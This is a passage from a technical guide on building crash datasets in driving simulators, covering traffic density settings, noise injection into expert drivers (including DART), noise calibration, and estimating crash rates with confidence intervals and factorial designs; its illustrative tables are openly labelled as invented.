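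Success rates on NoCrash fall as traffic gets denser partly because of the drivers being tested. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning that drove almost perfectly at every NoCrash traffic level. It used a short summary of its surroundings, which is easier to learn from than camera images.

The PGDrive paper reports that a policy can overfit to traffic density, learning to drive well only in traffic like that in its training. Training on more maps helped policies cope with different densities. If an expert trained in light traffic crashes more in heavy traffic, the cause may be its unfamiliarity with heavy traffic more than the density itself.

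In their MetaDrive experiments, Li and colleagues trained policies in traffic of varying density. They grouped the results by the number of training scenarios and did not give a crash rate for each density. Policies trained on more scenarios crashed less on unseen maps. MetaDrive's safe-driving tasks also have a separate density setting for obstacles such as cones and broken-down vehicles. Raising it makes driving harder without adding any moving traffic, so anyone studying the effect of traffic should hold it fixed.

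*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) doubled MetaDrive's traffic density to make its safe-driving task harder. The five learning methods it tested reached the destination in 68% to 78% of episodes, with average safety costs of 3.3 to 14.2 per episode. One method, which adjusts the penalty for unsafe driving during training, succeeded in 74% of episodes with a safety cost of 9.2. A similar method in the MetaDrive paper succeeded in 71% with a safety cost of 1.9.

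These two experiments don't show that doubling the traffic made driving about five times as dangerous, because they used different learning algorithms, the second trained for twice as many steps, and its cost also counted leaving the road. A fair comparison would run one fixed policy on the same maps and change only the traffic.

### Changing how the traffic behaves

Density is only one way to make traffic harder. Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022), in *How to Learn from Risk*, trained policies in a simulator based on SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. They randomised the traffic in four ways:

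| Change | Range | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a car appears at each entry point | 0.2 to 0.6 | Density |
| Preferred speed, as a multiple of the speed limit | 0.4 to 2.0 | Behaviour, and density indirectly |
| Emergency braking by a random vehicle ahead | Every 3 seconds | Behaviour |
| Change in the desired speed of a random vehicle ahead | Typically 5 m/s, for 3 seconds | Behaviour |

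The probability of adding a car at each draw sets how many cars enter the road, but the density also depends on how quickly they leave. If the simulator draws once per second with a probability of 0.2, an average of 720 cars enter per hour. This gives about 14 cars per kilometre if they drive at 50 km/h, and about 29 at 25 km/h. Slower drivers therefore make the road denser even if no more cars enter it.

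The preferred speeds were more extreme than the range in the table suggests. Schmidt and colleagues drew each driver's speed multiplier from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1.0, then clamped it to that range. If clamping moves every value outside the range to the nearest end of it, about 38% of drivers prefer to drive at 0.4 times the speed limit and about 10% at twice the limit. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, those speeds are 20 km/h and 100 km/h. This mix creates many large closing speeds, which would produce conflicts even in fairly light traffic.

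The sudden braking applied only to vehicles within a 60-degree cone in front of the ego vehicle. In light traffic the cone is often empty, so no vehicle brakes. In heavy traffic there is nearly always a vehicle in it, so a one-minute episode could contain 20 emergency stops. Comparing densities with sudden braking enabled would therefore mix the effect of extra cars with the effect of extra braking. Varying density with normal behaviour first, then adding the braking at a fixed density, would separate the two effects.

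Random braking is still useful because it produces situations that are rare in ordinary rule-based traffic, such as a lead vehicle stopping for no visible reason. In early experiments, adding it along with the random speed changes made the trained policies noticeably safer. The crash record should mark forced braking events so that users can distinguish crashes that followed them from crashes that followed only noise.

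A low crash rate can hide a lack of progress here, as low cost did for the slow policy described earlier. Schmidt and colleagues' method, SafeDQN, had no crashes when merging onto a motorway, compared with 2% for a standard method. But its average reward there was only 5, on a scale that gives 100 for reaching the goal and −100 for crashing or taking a wrong turn, so at most about half of its episodes can have reached the goal.

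### Choosing the density levels

A short pilot run is the best way to choose the density levels. Like the expert's baseline test, it should match the conditions of the main runs, including the traffic mode, and use the same seeds at each setting. The builder runs the pilot once without noise, and this run can also serve as the baseline test. The builder then repeats it with a moderate, fixed amount of noise so that there are enough crashes to compare.

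For each setting, record:

- the measured density around the ego vehicle
- the ego vehicle's mean speed
- the share of episodes in which it got blocked
- crashes per episode and per kilometre.

The definition of "blocked" should fit the length of the episode. Roach's developers counted a car as blocked during training if it stayed below 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds. A one-minute episode would end before that rule could apply, so 20 seconds would be more sensible there. A car waiting at a red light shouldn't count as blocked.

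The numbers below are invented, but they show how to read a pilot. It has 500 one-minute episodes per setting, with noise on.

| Setting | Vehicles per lane-km | Mean speed (m/s) | Blocked (%) | Crashes per 100 episodes | Crashes per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 16 | 0 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 26 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 7.7 |
| 0.4 | 38 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 3 | 41 | 4 | 22.2 |

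The top setting would be a poor choice, even though it has the most crashes per kilometre, because two in five episodes get stuck and most of the crashes would be bumps at walking pace. Settings of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give evenly spaced densities with little blocking. A setting of 0.4 could be worth adding for crashes in queues, but it doesn't clearly produce more crashes per episode than 0.3. The difference of 35 crashes against 30 could easily be chance.

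If many episodes get blocked at a density the builder needs, watching a few of them can help identify the cause. Reducing the number of pedestrians may clear a queue that starts at a crossing, as it did in CARLA. If two background cars have collided and blocked the road, the simulator can remove them, or the builder can end the episode and record why. If the ego vehicle stays still when the road ahead is clear, the fault is in the expert driver.

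The main runs should record both the density setting and the measured traffic density of every episode. Maps differ, so some episodes set to 0.2 will have denser traffic than some set to 0.3, and anyone studying how crashes depend on traffic will need the measured values.

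## Adding noise to the expert's actions

At each time step $t$ the expert computes an action $a^*_t$, and the simulator receives

$$a_t = \mathrm{clip}(a^*_t + \varepsilon_t,\ -1,\ 1)$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise and clipping keeps the result within the allowed range. A simulated car usually takes two such numbers, one for steering and one for the pedals, where negative values brake.

Clipping can bias noise that would otherwise average to zero. If the expert is already braking fully, at −1, noise can only weaken the braking. With a σ of 0.2 on this scale, the car would lose about 8% of its braking on average.

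Where to add the noise depends on which expert is driving. When a trained network drives in MetaDrive, the user passes its actions to the simulator and can add noise to them first. According to MetaDrive's *Action and Policy*, the built-in IDM driver works without outside actions, so noise passed in that way would have no effect. The user instead has to write a version of the IDM driver that adds noise to its own actions.

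### Six kinds of disturbance

In the table below, $z$ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Disturbance | Rule | Error it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian noise | $\varepsilon_t = \sigma z_t$ | Jitter in a sensor or motor |
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise | $\varepsilon_t = \rho\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z_t$ | A tired driver wandering in the lane, a gusty crosswind |
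| Occasional random actions | With probability $p$, replace $a^*_t$ with a random action | A software glitch, a foot on the wrong pedal |
| Held errors | $\varepsilon_t = d$ for a time $h$, then 0 | Pulling the wheel while reaching for something |
| Delayed actions | $a_t = a^*_{t-k}$ | Reaction time, slow computation |
| Changed parameters | $\theta' = \theta e^{sz}$, with one draw per episode | Tailgating, speeding |

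**Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise** is the usual choice for a disturbance that drifts over time. Each value is $\rho = e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$ times the previous one plus fresh Gaussian noise, where $\Delta t$ is the step length and $\tau$ is the correlation time. With steps of 0.1 s and a correlation time of 0.5 s, $\rho$ is 0.82. Giving the fresh noise a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ keeps the standard deviation of the disturbance at $\sigma$, so the builder can set $\sigma$ and $\tau$ independently.

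```
noise = sigma * normal()
for each step:
    a_expert = expert(state)
    a = clip(a_expert + noise, -1, 1)
    record(a_expert, noise, a)
    simulate(a)
    noise = rho * noise + sigma * sqrt(1 - rho^2) * normal()
```

Many code libraries instead define the noise by $\theta$, the rate at which it is pulled towards zero, and a σ that is not its typical size, which is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\theta}$. A user who enters 0.2 for σ and 0.15 per second for $\theta$ gets noise with a typical size of 0.37 and a correlation time of 6.7 s, which is probably not what they wanted.

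**Occasional random actions** suit simulators in which the driver picks from a short list of manoeuvres, such as highway-env in its usual setup. They are too violent for direct steering at speed. At 20 m/s, holding the wheels at 0.4 rad for one 0.1 s step would turn a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase by about 17 degrees, if its tyres kept their grip. A milder version occasionally adds a small error to the driver's action. *Multi-Task Conditional Imitation Learning for Autonomous Navigation at Crowded Intersections* (2022) describes a simulator that added a little uniform noise to a human driver's steering with probability 0.1 at each step.

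**Held errors** can have a smoother shape. The paper that introduced the CARLA simulator, *CARLA* (2017), used a triangular steering error, which grows steadily to a peak and then shrinks back to zero:

$$\varepsilon(t) = s\,g\,\max\left(0,\ 1 - \left|\frac{2(t-t_0)}{h} - 1\right|\right)$$

Here $s$ is a random sign, $g$ the peak, $t_0$ the start and $h$ the duration. The shape was meant to imitate the gradual drift of a poorly trained controller. Codevilla and colleagues used the same shape in the driving data for training their NoCrash policies. An error began with probability 0.1 in each second of driving, lasted between 0.5 and 2 s, and peaked at 0.15 on the normalised scale.

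A builder can also freeze the expert's whole action for a second or two, which is closer to a driver looking at a phone. Unlike with an added error, the expert can't correct anything until the freeze ends. This is nearly harmless on a straight road in steady traffic, but dangerous if the car ahead brakes during the freeze. I expect it to produce crashes that depend closely on the traffic, which is what the method is for.

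**Delayed actions** let the gap to the car ahead shrink before the expert responds. If the expert's car is closing at 10 m/s, a one-second delay shortens the gap by 10 m. Delaying the steering makes the expert correct for a position that the car has already left. The lane-keeping expert in the worked example below would swing more and more widely on an empty road if its steering lagged by more than about 0.3 s. Human drivers react more slowly than that without weaving, partly because they look ahead. It is safer to delay only the pedals.

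**Changed parameters** alter how the expert decides. For an IDM expert, the obvious ones to change are the headway, the desired speed and the comfortable braking rate. Shortening the headway may achieve little by itself, since the IDM fitted to German motorway data kept a headway of only about 0.4 s and still hardly ever crashed. Making the expert misjudge the leader's speed is more promising. In the earlier IDM example, a car doing 25 m/s brakes at 1.3 m/s² for a leader that is 100 m ahead and doing 15 m/s. If the IDM instead receives 20 m/s as the leader's speed, it brakes at only 0.3 m/s². A trained network has no headway setting to change, but a builder can add the same speed error to its observations.

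### Why persistence matters

Take a car at speed $v$ on a straight road, with wheelbase $L$ (the distance between its axles) and its front wheels turned by a small error $d$. In the bicycle model its heading changes at a rate of $vd/L$. After a time $t$ the heading is wrong by $vdt/L$, so the car is moving sideways at $v^2dt/L$. Adding up this growing sideways speed gives the displacement

$$y = \frac{v^2}{2L}\,d\,t^2$$

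At 20 m/s, a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase moves 0.74 m sideways if its steering angle is off by 0.01 rad (about half a degree) for 1 s.

Now replace the single error with ten independent ones of the same typical size, one every 0.1 s. Each turns the car slightly, and the turn carries it sideways for the rest of the second, but some errors point left and others right. Their variances add up, which gives a typical displacement of about

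$$y_{\text{typ}} \approx \frac{v^2\sigma}{L}\sqrt{\frac{\Delta t\,t^3}{3}}$$

or 0.27 m. If the simulator draws a new error every 0.01 s instead, this falls to 0.09 m. So two people who use independent noise with the same σ can get quite different results simply because their simulators have different step lengths.

These figures apply only if nobody corrects the steering. A simple lane-keeping expert might steer back by 0.027 rad for every metre it is off centre, and by 0.54 rad for every radian its heading is wrong. With a constant error of 0.01 rad, the car then drifts until it is 0.37 m off centre, where the correction cancels the error. After the first second it has moved 0.22 m, compared with 0.74 m without correction. The drift from independent errors shrinks by a similar factor, from 0.27 m to 0.07 m.

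The table lists the displacement without corrections and the typical offset after this expert has been correcting for a long time. The typical error is 0.01 rad in every row.

| Steering error | After 1 s, no corrections (m) | Long run, with corrections (m) |
|---|---|---|
| New independent error every 0.1 s | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Correlation time 0.5 s | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Correlation time 1 s | 0.65 | 0.28 |
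| Correlation time 2 s | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Constant | 0.74 | 0.37 |

Increasing the noise's correlation time from zero to half a second produces most of the gain. Past about 2 s, a longer correlation time adds little, so the builder has to raise σ to push the car further.

Even the constant error is too small to cause a sideswipe here. Two cars 2 m wide, driving side by side in the middle of lanes 3.5 m wide, have 1.5 m between them. Offsets grow in proportion to σ, so with an error of 0.02 rad and a correlation time of 1 s, the typical offset is 0.55 m, and contact requires one 2.7 times as large. An offset that large is rare at any given moment, but there are many chances for one to occur in a minute of driving.

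Speed matters even more than σ because the formula squares it. In the earlier density example, cars moved at 20.8 m/s in the lightest traffic and 4.2 m/s in the heaviest. The same steering error, uncorrected for the same time, would move a car about 25 times as far in the light traffic. An experiment that varies density with a fixed σ therefore also varies the size of the disturbance greatly. One remedy is to fix the typical sideways acceleration, $v^2\sigma/L$, and calculate σ from the current speed. An acceleration of 1.5 m/s² corresponds to 0.01 rad at 20 m/s and 0.04 rad at 10 m/s. Below walking pace the formula gives absurdly large angles, so σ needs an upper limit.

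### Converting simulator actions into steering angles

A normalised steering action of 0.1 means a tenth of the car's maximum steering angle, which differs between simulators. In highway-env's optional continuous mode, described in *Actions*, the driver sets the steering directly and an action of 1 means 0.785 rad (45 degrees). The default maximum in CARLA's source code is 70 degrees. In MetaDrive the maximum varies between vehicles, and the environment for randomised vehicles draws it from 10 to 80 degrees.

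| Simulator | Steering angle at an action of 1 | Normalised σ for a typical error of 0.01 rad |
|---|---|---|
| highway-env, continuous mode | 45° | 0.013 |
| CARLA, default | 70° | 0.008 |
| MetaDrive, lowest random value | 10° | 0.057 |
| MetaDrive, highest random value | 80° | 0.007 |

In highway-env, a σ of 0.1 for steering noise corresponds to 4.5 degrees. At 20 m/s, that angle would mean a sideways acceleration of nearly 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. With MetaDrive's randomised vehicles, the same σ can correspond to steering angles that differ by a factor of eight, so the builder should either fix the maximum steering angle or set σ by dividing the intended noise angle by each vehicle's maximum.

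The 70-degree figure for CARLA may hold only at low speed. CARLA's *Control and monitor vehicle physics* covers an adjustable steering curve. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, whose *unreal.VehicleSteeringConfig* defines such a curve as the maximum steering at each forward speed. A car at motorway speed may therefore turn its wheels much less for the same action.

The effective steering angle is easy to measure by driving at a steady speed on a flat open area, applying a small constant steering action, and recording how fast the heading changes. The angle is that rate times $L/v$, where $L$ is the wheelbase and $v$ is the speed. A car with a 2.7 m wheelbase that turns at 0.074 rad/s at 20 m/s has an effective angle of 0.01 rad.

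Noise on the pedals also has to be converted into physical units. In highway-env, an action of 1 means 5 m/s² by default, so a σ of 0.1 is 0.5 m/s². An error of that size lasting 2 s moves the car only 1 m along the road. MetaDrive converts the action into engine or brake force, so the acceleration also depends on the car's mass. A simulator from Emerge Lab has a mode in which actions set the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Noise added to the jerk accumulates before it reaches the car's speed, so even independent errors would change the speed fairly smoothly.

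### How DART sets the noise

Imitation learning uses noise injection for a different purpose, to reduce the mismatch between training and test situations, called covariate shift. A network that only copies an expert makes small errors, which take it into situations the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors. An earlier remedy, DAgger, lets the learner drive and asks the expert what the learner should have done, so the learner goes through some bad situations during training.

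Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, disturbed the expert instead. The expert demonstrates the task while noise pushes it off course, so the data includes its recoveries. DART tries to match the noise to the errors the learner will make. It trains a first learner on some demonstrations, compares its actions with the expert's, and sets the covariance of the noise to

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)^{\top}$$

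where $\hat\pi(x_t)$ and $\pi^*(x_t)$ are the learner's and the expert's actions in state $x_t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. For a single control such as steering, this is the mean squared difference. If the learner's steering differs from the expert's by 0.02, −0.01, 0.03 and −0.02 rad at four steps, σ is 0.021 rad.

The next demonstrations use this noise, and the cycle can repeat. Since the final learner may make larger errors than the first comparison suggests, DART then rescales the covariance:

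$$\Sigma = \frac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the variances of the separate controls, and $\alpha$ is a guess at the final learner's total squared error. With one control, $\hat\Sigma$ cancels out and the noise variance is $\alpha/T$. Measuring $\hat\Sigma$ then matters only if the user bases $\alpha$ on it, as Laskey and colleagues did.

The justification is a bound on the covariate shift. Let $J$ be the learner's total error over an episode, with the error at each step between 0 and 1. Then

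$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{noisy expert}}[J] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[J]\big| \le T\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{learner}}\,\|\,p_{\text{noisy expert}}\big)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how poorly the noisy expert's drives cover the learner's. Without noise, the expert takes only one action in each state, so the divergence is infinite as soon as the learner takes a different one. Gaussian noise gives every action some probability and makes the divergence finite. The guarantee is still loose. The left side can never exceed $T$ anyway, so the bound is informative only when the divergence is below 2.

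Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four simulated walking tasks and a real robot arm, but not on driving. In the walking tasks it performed as well as DAgger. On the hardest, a simulated humanoid, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time, and the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%. In the arm experiment, four people taught the robot to reach an object in a cluttered cupboard. The robot succeeded in 79% of trials after training with DART and 49% after plain copying. With twice the noise variance it succeeded in 72%, perhaps because the people found the stronger noise hard to handle.

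Laskey and colleagues also found that noise of equal size on every control did badly. But Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that noise of one fixed size in all directions is enough to stop errors from compounding, and found in experiments that DART could do worse than this on the humanoid.

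I think the size of the noise explains most of the conflict. The plain noise in the DART experiments had a fixed variance of 1 on each control, for a total of 17 across the humanoid's 17 controls. In a further test, randomly shaped noise with a total variance of 0.5 worked about as well as DART. The overall size of the noise therefore probably matters more than its shape, which helps a builder who has only steering and pedals to disturb.

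The 2025 proof assumes that the expert is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance fades with time. If the noise never exceeds some size $e$, the deviation it causes never exceeds $Ce/(1-\rho)$, where $C$ is a constant and $\rho$, here, is the fraction of the effect that remains after each step. The lane-keeping expert that settled 0.37 m off centre behaves this way. This limit is reassuring for imitation learning, because the expert always comes back. To generate crashes, the noise has to push the car further than the free space around it before the expert can bring it back.

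DART's own estimate is therefore a sensible low noise level, at which the expert mostly recovers. The estimate can be too high, though, when there are several good actions. If an expert could merge either ahead of a lorry or behind it, a learner that picks the option the expert didn't choose appears to have made a large error, which inflates σ. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (Oh, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021) extended DART to experts with several good options, again on a robot arm.

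### What later driving work does

The first driving studies to use noise injection changed how the noise varied over time. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) replaced DART's noise, which is independent at each time step, with a triangular error that grows and then shrinks, so that the car would drift. In an example from their data, the car drifts right for about a second, and the human driver then takes another second and a half to correct it. The network trained only on the driver's corrections, so it did not learn to drift.

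Only 12 minutes of the two hours of driving data from CARLA had noise. The network trained on all of this data reached its destination in 88% of episodes in the town where it trained and 64% in a new one, compared with 56% and 22% when trained without the noisy data. A real truck, one fifth of full size, needed an average of 0.67 human interventions per run with noisy training data and 8.67 without. The human driver in CARLA found the strong noise exhausting, but a programmed expert would not have this problem.

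The technique is still in use. *End-to-End Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-Learning* (2024) used 100 ten-minute episodes in which CARLA's autopilot drove with noise added to the steering. The 2022 project at crowded intersections stored only successful episodes with good control. To generate crashes, one could run much the same code with a larger σ and keep the episodes that the 2022 project discarded.

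Other methods produce examples of recovery without disturbing a live expert. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) slightly shifts and rotates the ego vehicle in recorded data. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) estimates the noise from a robot policy's predictions along recorded demonstrations, and matched the best noise level from a sweep without needing to run one. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) generates new observation-action pairs from the demonstrations, with no hand-designed noise. These methods save the expert's time, but they edit or extend data near successful demonstrations, so they are poorly suited to finding which disturbances end in a crash.

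A driving policy may not always need recovery demonstrations to learn to recover. The policy in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) sometimes returned to the road after a large deviation, though its training data contained none.

None of this work tunes random noise to make a competent expert crash. Directed search does choose disturbances for that purpose, but random noise must be calibrated separately.

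### Calibrating the noise

The noise level σ should be large enough to make the expert fail in difficult traffic, but small enough that it would still drive successfully on an empty road.

1. Write σ in radians for steering and in m/s² for the pedals, then convert to normalised actions.
2. Choose a correlation time between 0.5 and 2 s, about as long as the steering errors in the CARLA work lasted. Keep it fixed at first.
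3. Run the expert with no traffic and raise σ until the car leaves the road in more than about 1% of episodes. The largest value below that point is the upper limit.
4. Run the same values of σ at a medium traffic density, using the same seeds for each. Include σ = 0.
5. Pick a high level near the upper limit and a low level at which the expert nearly always recovers. DART's estimate can supply the low one if a learner is available.
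6. Repeat with a second correlation time, then calibrate the pedal noise separately with the steering noise off.
7. Check both levels at the lowest and highest planned densities, where the car's speed will be different.

The invented results below are for steering noise with a correlation time of 1 s and 500 one-minute episodes per cell.

| σ (rad) | Left the road, no traffic (%) | Hit a vehicle, medium traffic (%) | Left the road, medium traffic (%) |
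|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 9 | 0.4 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 31 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 64 | 38 | 45 |

Here 0.02 rad is a good high noise level and 0.01 rad a good low one. At 0.03 rad the car runs off the road even when it is alone, although there are over three times as many collisions, which helps if computing time is short. At 0.05 rad most of the collisions would involve a car that was already out of control.

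The noise should have its own random number generator and seed. If it shares a generator with the traffic, turning off the noise to rerun a crash can also change where the other cars appear, in which case the rerun doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. Storing the expert's action, the noise and the final action at each step also lets researchers see how strongly the expert acted to recover.

### Signs of bad noise

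Noise drawn independently at each step makes the steering shake back and forth several times a second, which neither people nor working controllers do. With σ = 0.01 rad and a new draw every 0.1 s, the front-wheel angle typically changes by 0.014 rad between steps. With the same σ and a correlation time of 1 s, it changes by 0.004 rad. A longer correlation time, usually with a smaller σ, fixes the shaking.

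Steering noise can produce turns that real tyres could not. Tyres on a dry road can accelerate a car at roughly 8 m/s² in any direction, which limits steering for a 2.7 m wheelbase to about 0.054 rad at 20 m/s and 0.024 rad at 30 m/s. If the noise pushes steering past these limits, a car in a bicycle-model simulator turns anyway, and the resulting crash could not happen on a real road. Recording the peak sideways acceleration of every episode and checking the largest values can help identify these crashes.

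Sometimes the car leaves the road within a few seconds of the noise starting, whatever the map. These crashes appear as a tall spike at the left of a histogram of crash times. If σ is reasonable, the cause may be a unit error, such as degrees entered as radians, or a delay that has made the expert's steering unstable.

Crashes are probably mostly unrelated to traffic if their total number hardly changes with traffic density, or if most of them involve barriers and kerbs. A single crash can be tested by replaying the same noise on the same map with the other cars removed. If the ego vehicle still leaves the road at about the same moment, the traffic had little effect. A collision with another vehicle can be tested by keeping the noise and changing the traffic seed. If the ego vehicle hits something in nearly every version, the crash didn't depend on the particular arrangement of traffic.

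## Planning the runs and estimating crash rates

An invented experiment illustrates how to plan the runs. It tests every combination of five traffic densities and five scales of steering noise, with 400 one-minute episodes in each of the 25 cells. The 10,000 episodes would take about five and a half hours at MetaDrive's published speed. The table gives the number of crashes in each cell.

| Density setting | σ = 0 | 0.005 rad | 0.01 rad | 0.015 rad | 0.02 rad | Total |
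|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 25 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 23 | 48 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 22 | 36 | 77 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 33 | 53 | 112 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 45 | 72 | 153 |
| Total | 9 | 24 | 65 | 121 | 196 | 415 |

### How precise each crash rate is

At a density of 0.3 and a σ of 0.005 rad, 8 of the 400 episodes end in a crash, which is 2%. Another 400 episodes would probably give a different count. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the count:

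$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of episodes, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.02$ and $n = 400$, this is

$$\frac{0.0248 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.000049 + 0.000006}}{1.0096} = \frac{0.0248 \pm 0.0145}{1.0096}$$

or about 1.0% to 3.9%. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 0.6% to 3.4%. It works badly for rare events, and for a cell with no crashes it has no width at all.

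The cell with the lightest traffic and no noise had no crashes, but its true rate may not be zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 400 episodes without a crash is $(1-p)^{400}$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/400} \approx 0.0075$$

So the rate could still be as high as 0.75%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of episodes. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes without a crash. (The Wilson formula gives 0.95% for the empty cell, mainly because it allows for a 2.5% error on each side instead of 5% on one.)

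Halving the width of a confidence interval takes roughly four times as many episodes. With 25 cells, about one of the 95% intervals will miss the true crash rate by chance.

### Separating density, noise and their interaction

In this full factorial design, every density appears with every noise scale, so each episode helps to measure both effects. Averaged over the noise scales, the crash rate rises from 1.25% at the lowest density to 7.65% at the highest, with each rate estimated from 2,000 episodes. Averaged over the densities, it rises from 0.45% without noise to 9.8% at the highest noise scale.

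A smaller plan could vary density at one noise scale and then vary noise at one density. It would need only nine cells, but it couldn't show whether the effect of noise depends on density (an interaction).

At a density of 0.1 and a σ of 0.005 rad, the crash rate is 0.5%. Raising only the density to 0.3 gives 2%, and raising only σ to 0.02 rad gives 3%. Raising both gives an observed rate of 18%, which is more than if the two effects added up (0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 4.5%) or multiplied (0.5 × 4 × 6 = 12%).

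The crash rate is 13.5 points, give or take 4.4, above the 4.5% predicted if the effects add, so together they clearly do more than add. It is uncertain whether they do more than multiply, because the 12% predicted in that case depends on a starting cell with only two crashes. One crash in that cell would have made the prediction 24%, and three would have made it 8%.

A logistic regression answers this better because it uses the crashes in all 25 cells:

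$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_D D + \beta_S S + \beta_{DS}\,DS$$

$D$ is the traffic density and $S$ is the noise scale. If $\beta_{DS}$ is zero, density and noise each multiply the odds of a crash by their own factor, which for rare crashes is nearly the same as multiplying the probability. $D$ should be measured in the noise-free runs, since a swerving ego vehicle can change the density of the traffic around it.

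If two conditions always change together, a regression can't separate their effects. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested a training method on three MetaDrive settings called Easy, Medium and Hard. From Easy to Hard, traffic density rose from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.35, and the maps grew from three road blocks to five to seven. The method made results worse on Easy and seemed to improve them on Hard, but it's unclear from the experiment whether the traffic or the maps made the difference.

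### Using the same maps in every cell

Some maps are harder than others, for example because they contain a roundabout. If each cell had its own 400 maps, some of the differences between cells would come from the maps. Running the same 400 maps in every cell removes this source of error.

It also makes comparisons more precise. At a density of 0.3, raising σ from 0.01 to 0.02 rad raises the number of crashes from 24 to 72, or by 12 percentage points. With different maps, the margin of error on that difference would be about 4.4 points. Suppose instead that the maps are the same and that 16 of them produce a crash at both noise scales. Then 8 maps produce one only at the lower scale and 56 only at the higher, and the margin is

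$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{(8+56) - (56-8)^2/400}}{400} \approx 0.037$$

or 3.7 points. Getting the same precision with different maps would take about 560 episodes per cell.

The traffic and the noise can be matched in a similar way. With one noise seed per map, the car gets the same pattern of steering errors at every noise scale, and only the size of the errors changes. The starting traffic can be identical across noise scales but not across densities, because a denser setting adds cars.

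Because the cells reuse the same maps, the 2,000 episodes in a row of the table cover only 400 maps, and a Wilson interval for the row would usually be too narrow. A bootstrap over maps avoids this problem. It draws 400 maps at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the episodes of each map it draws, and recalculates the crash rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

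### Moving later runs to productive cells

After the first batch, it makes sense to run more episodes in the cells that yield useful crashes. The cell with a density of 0.3 and a σ of 0.005 rad is a poor choice. Its crash rate is 2%, but the expert crashes in 1% of episodes at that density without noise, so about half of the cell's crashes might have happened anyway.

Putting every new episode in the most productive cell would give a lot of very similar crashes. A more varied plan might aim for 100 crashes in each of four cells:

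| Density, σ | Crash rate | Crashes so far | Extra episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.01 rad | 3% | 12 | 2,930 |
| 0.3, 0.01 rad | 6% | 24 | 1,270 |
| 0.2, 0.02 rad | 9% | 36 | 710 |
| 0.3, 0.02 rad | 18% | 72 | 160 |

This takes about 5,070 episodes and should add 256 crashes. The same number of episodes in the last cell alone would add about 910. The new episodes should use new maps, since rerunning the old maps with the same seeds would repeat the old results.

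The share of crashes in the whole dataset depends on how the new runs are divided among the cells, even though the expert drives the same way in each case. It is 4.2% after the first batch, and would rise to 4.5% under the varied plan or 8.8% if all the new runs went to the last cell. Crash rates should therefore be reported for each cell. An average over cells needs stated weights, and an estimate of the real-world crash rate needs importance weights, which correct for how much more often dangerous conditions occur in the simulator than on real roads.

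Choosing cells by their crash counts also biases the estimated crash rates. If all 25 cells had a true rate of 2%, the highest count would typically be around 14, or 3.5%, by chance. For a cell chosen for its high count, the later episodes give a less biased estimate than the first batch.

### The MetaDrive seed problem

A plan like this assumes that a seed always leads to the intended scenario. Two papers by Tetteh and Fleming, *Seeing Before Colliding* (June 2026) and the September 2026 paper with the Easy, Medium and Hard settings, show how this assumption can fail. The September paper studies the same method and includes the June results as an "earlier evaluation", but it doesn't cite the June paper. Its Easy and Medium figures are the same as June's, and its Hard figures are the averages of the first three of June's five training runs.

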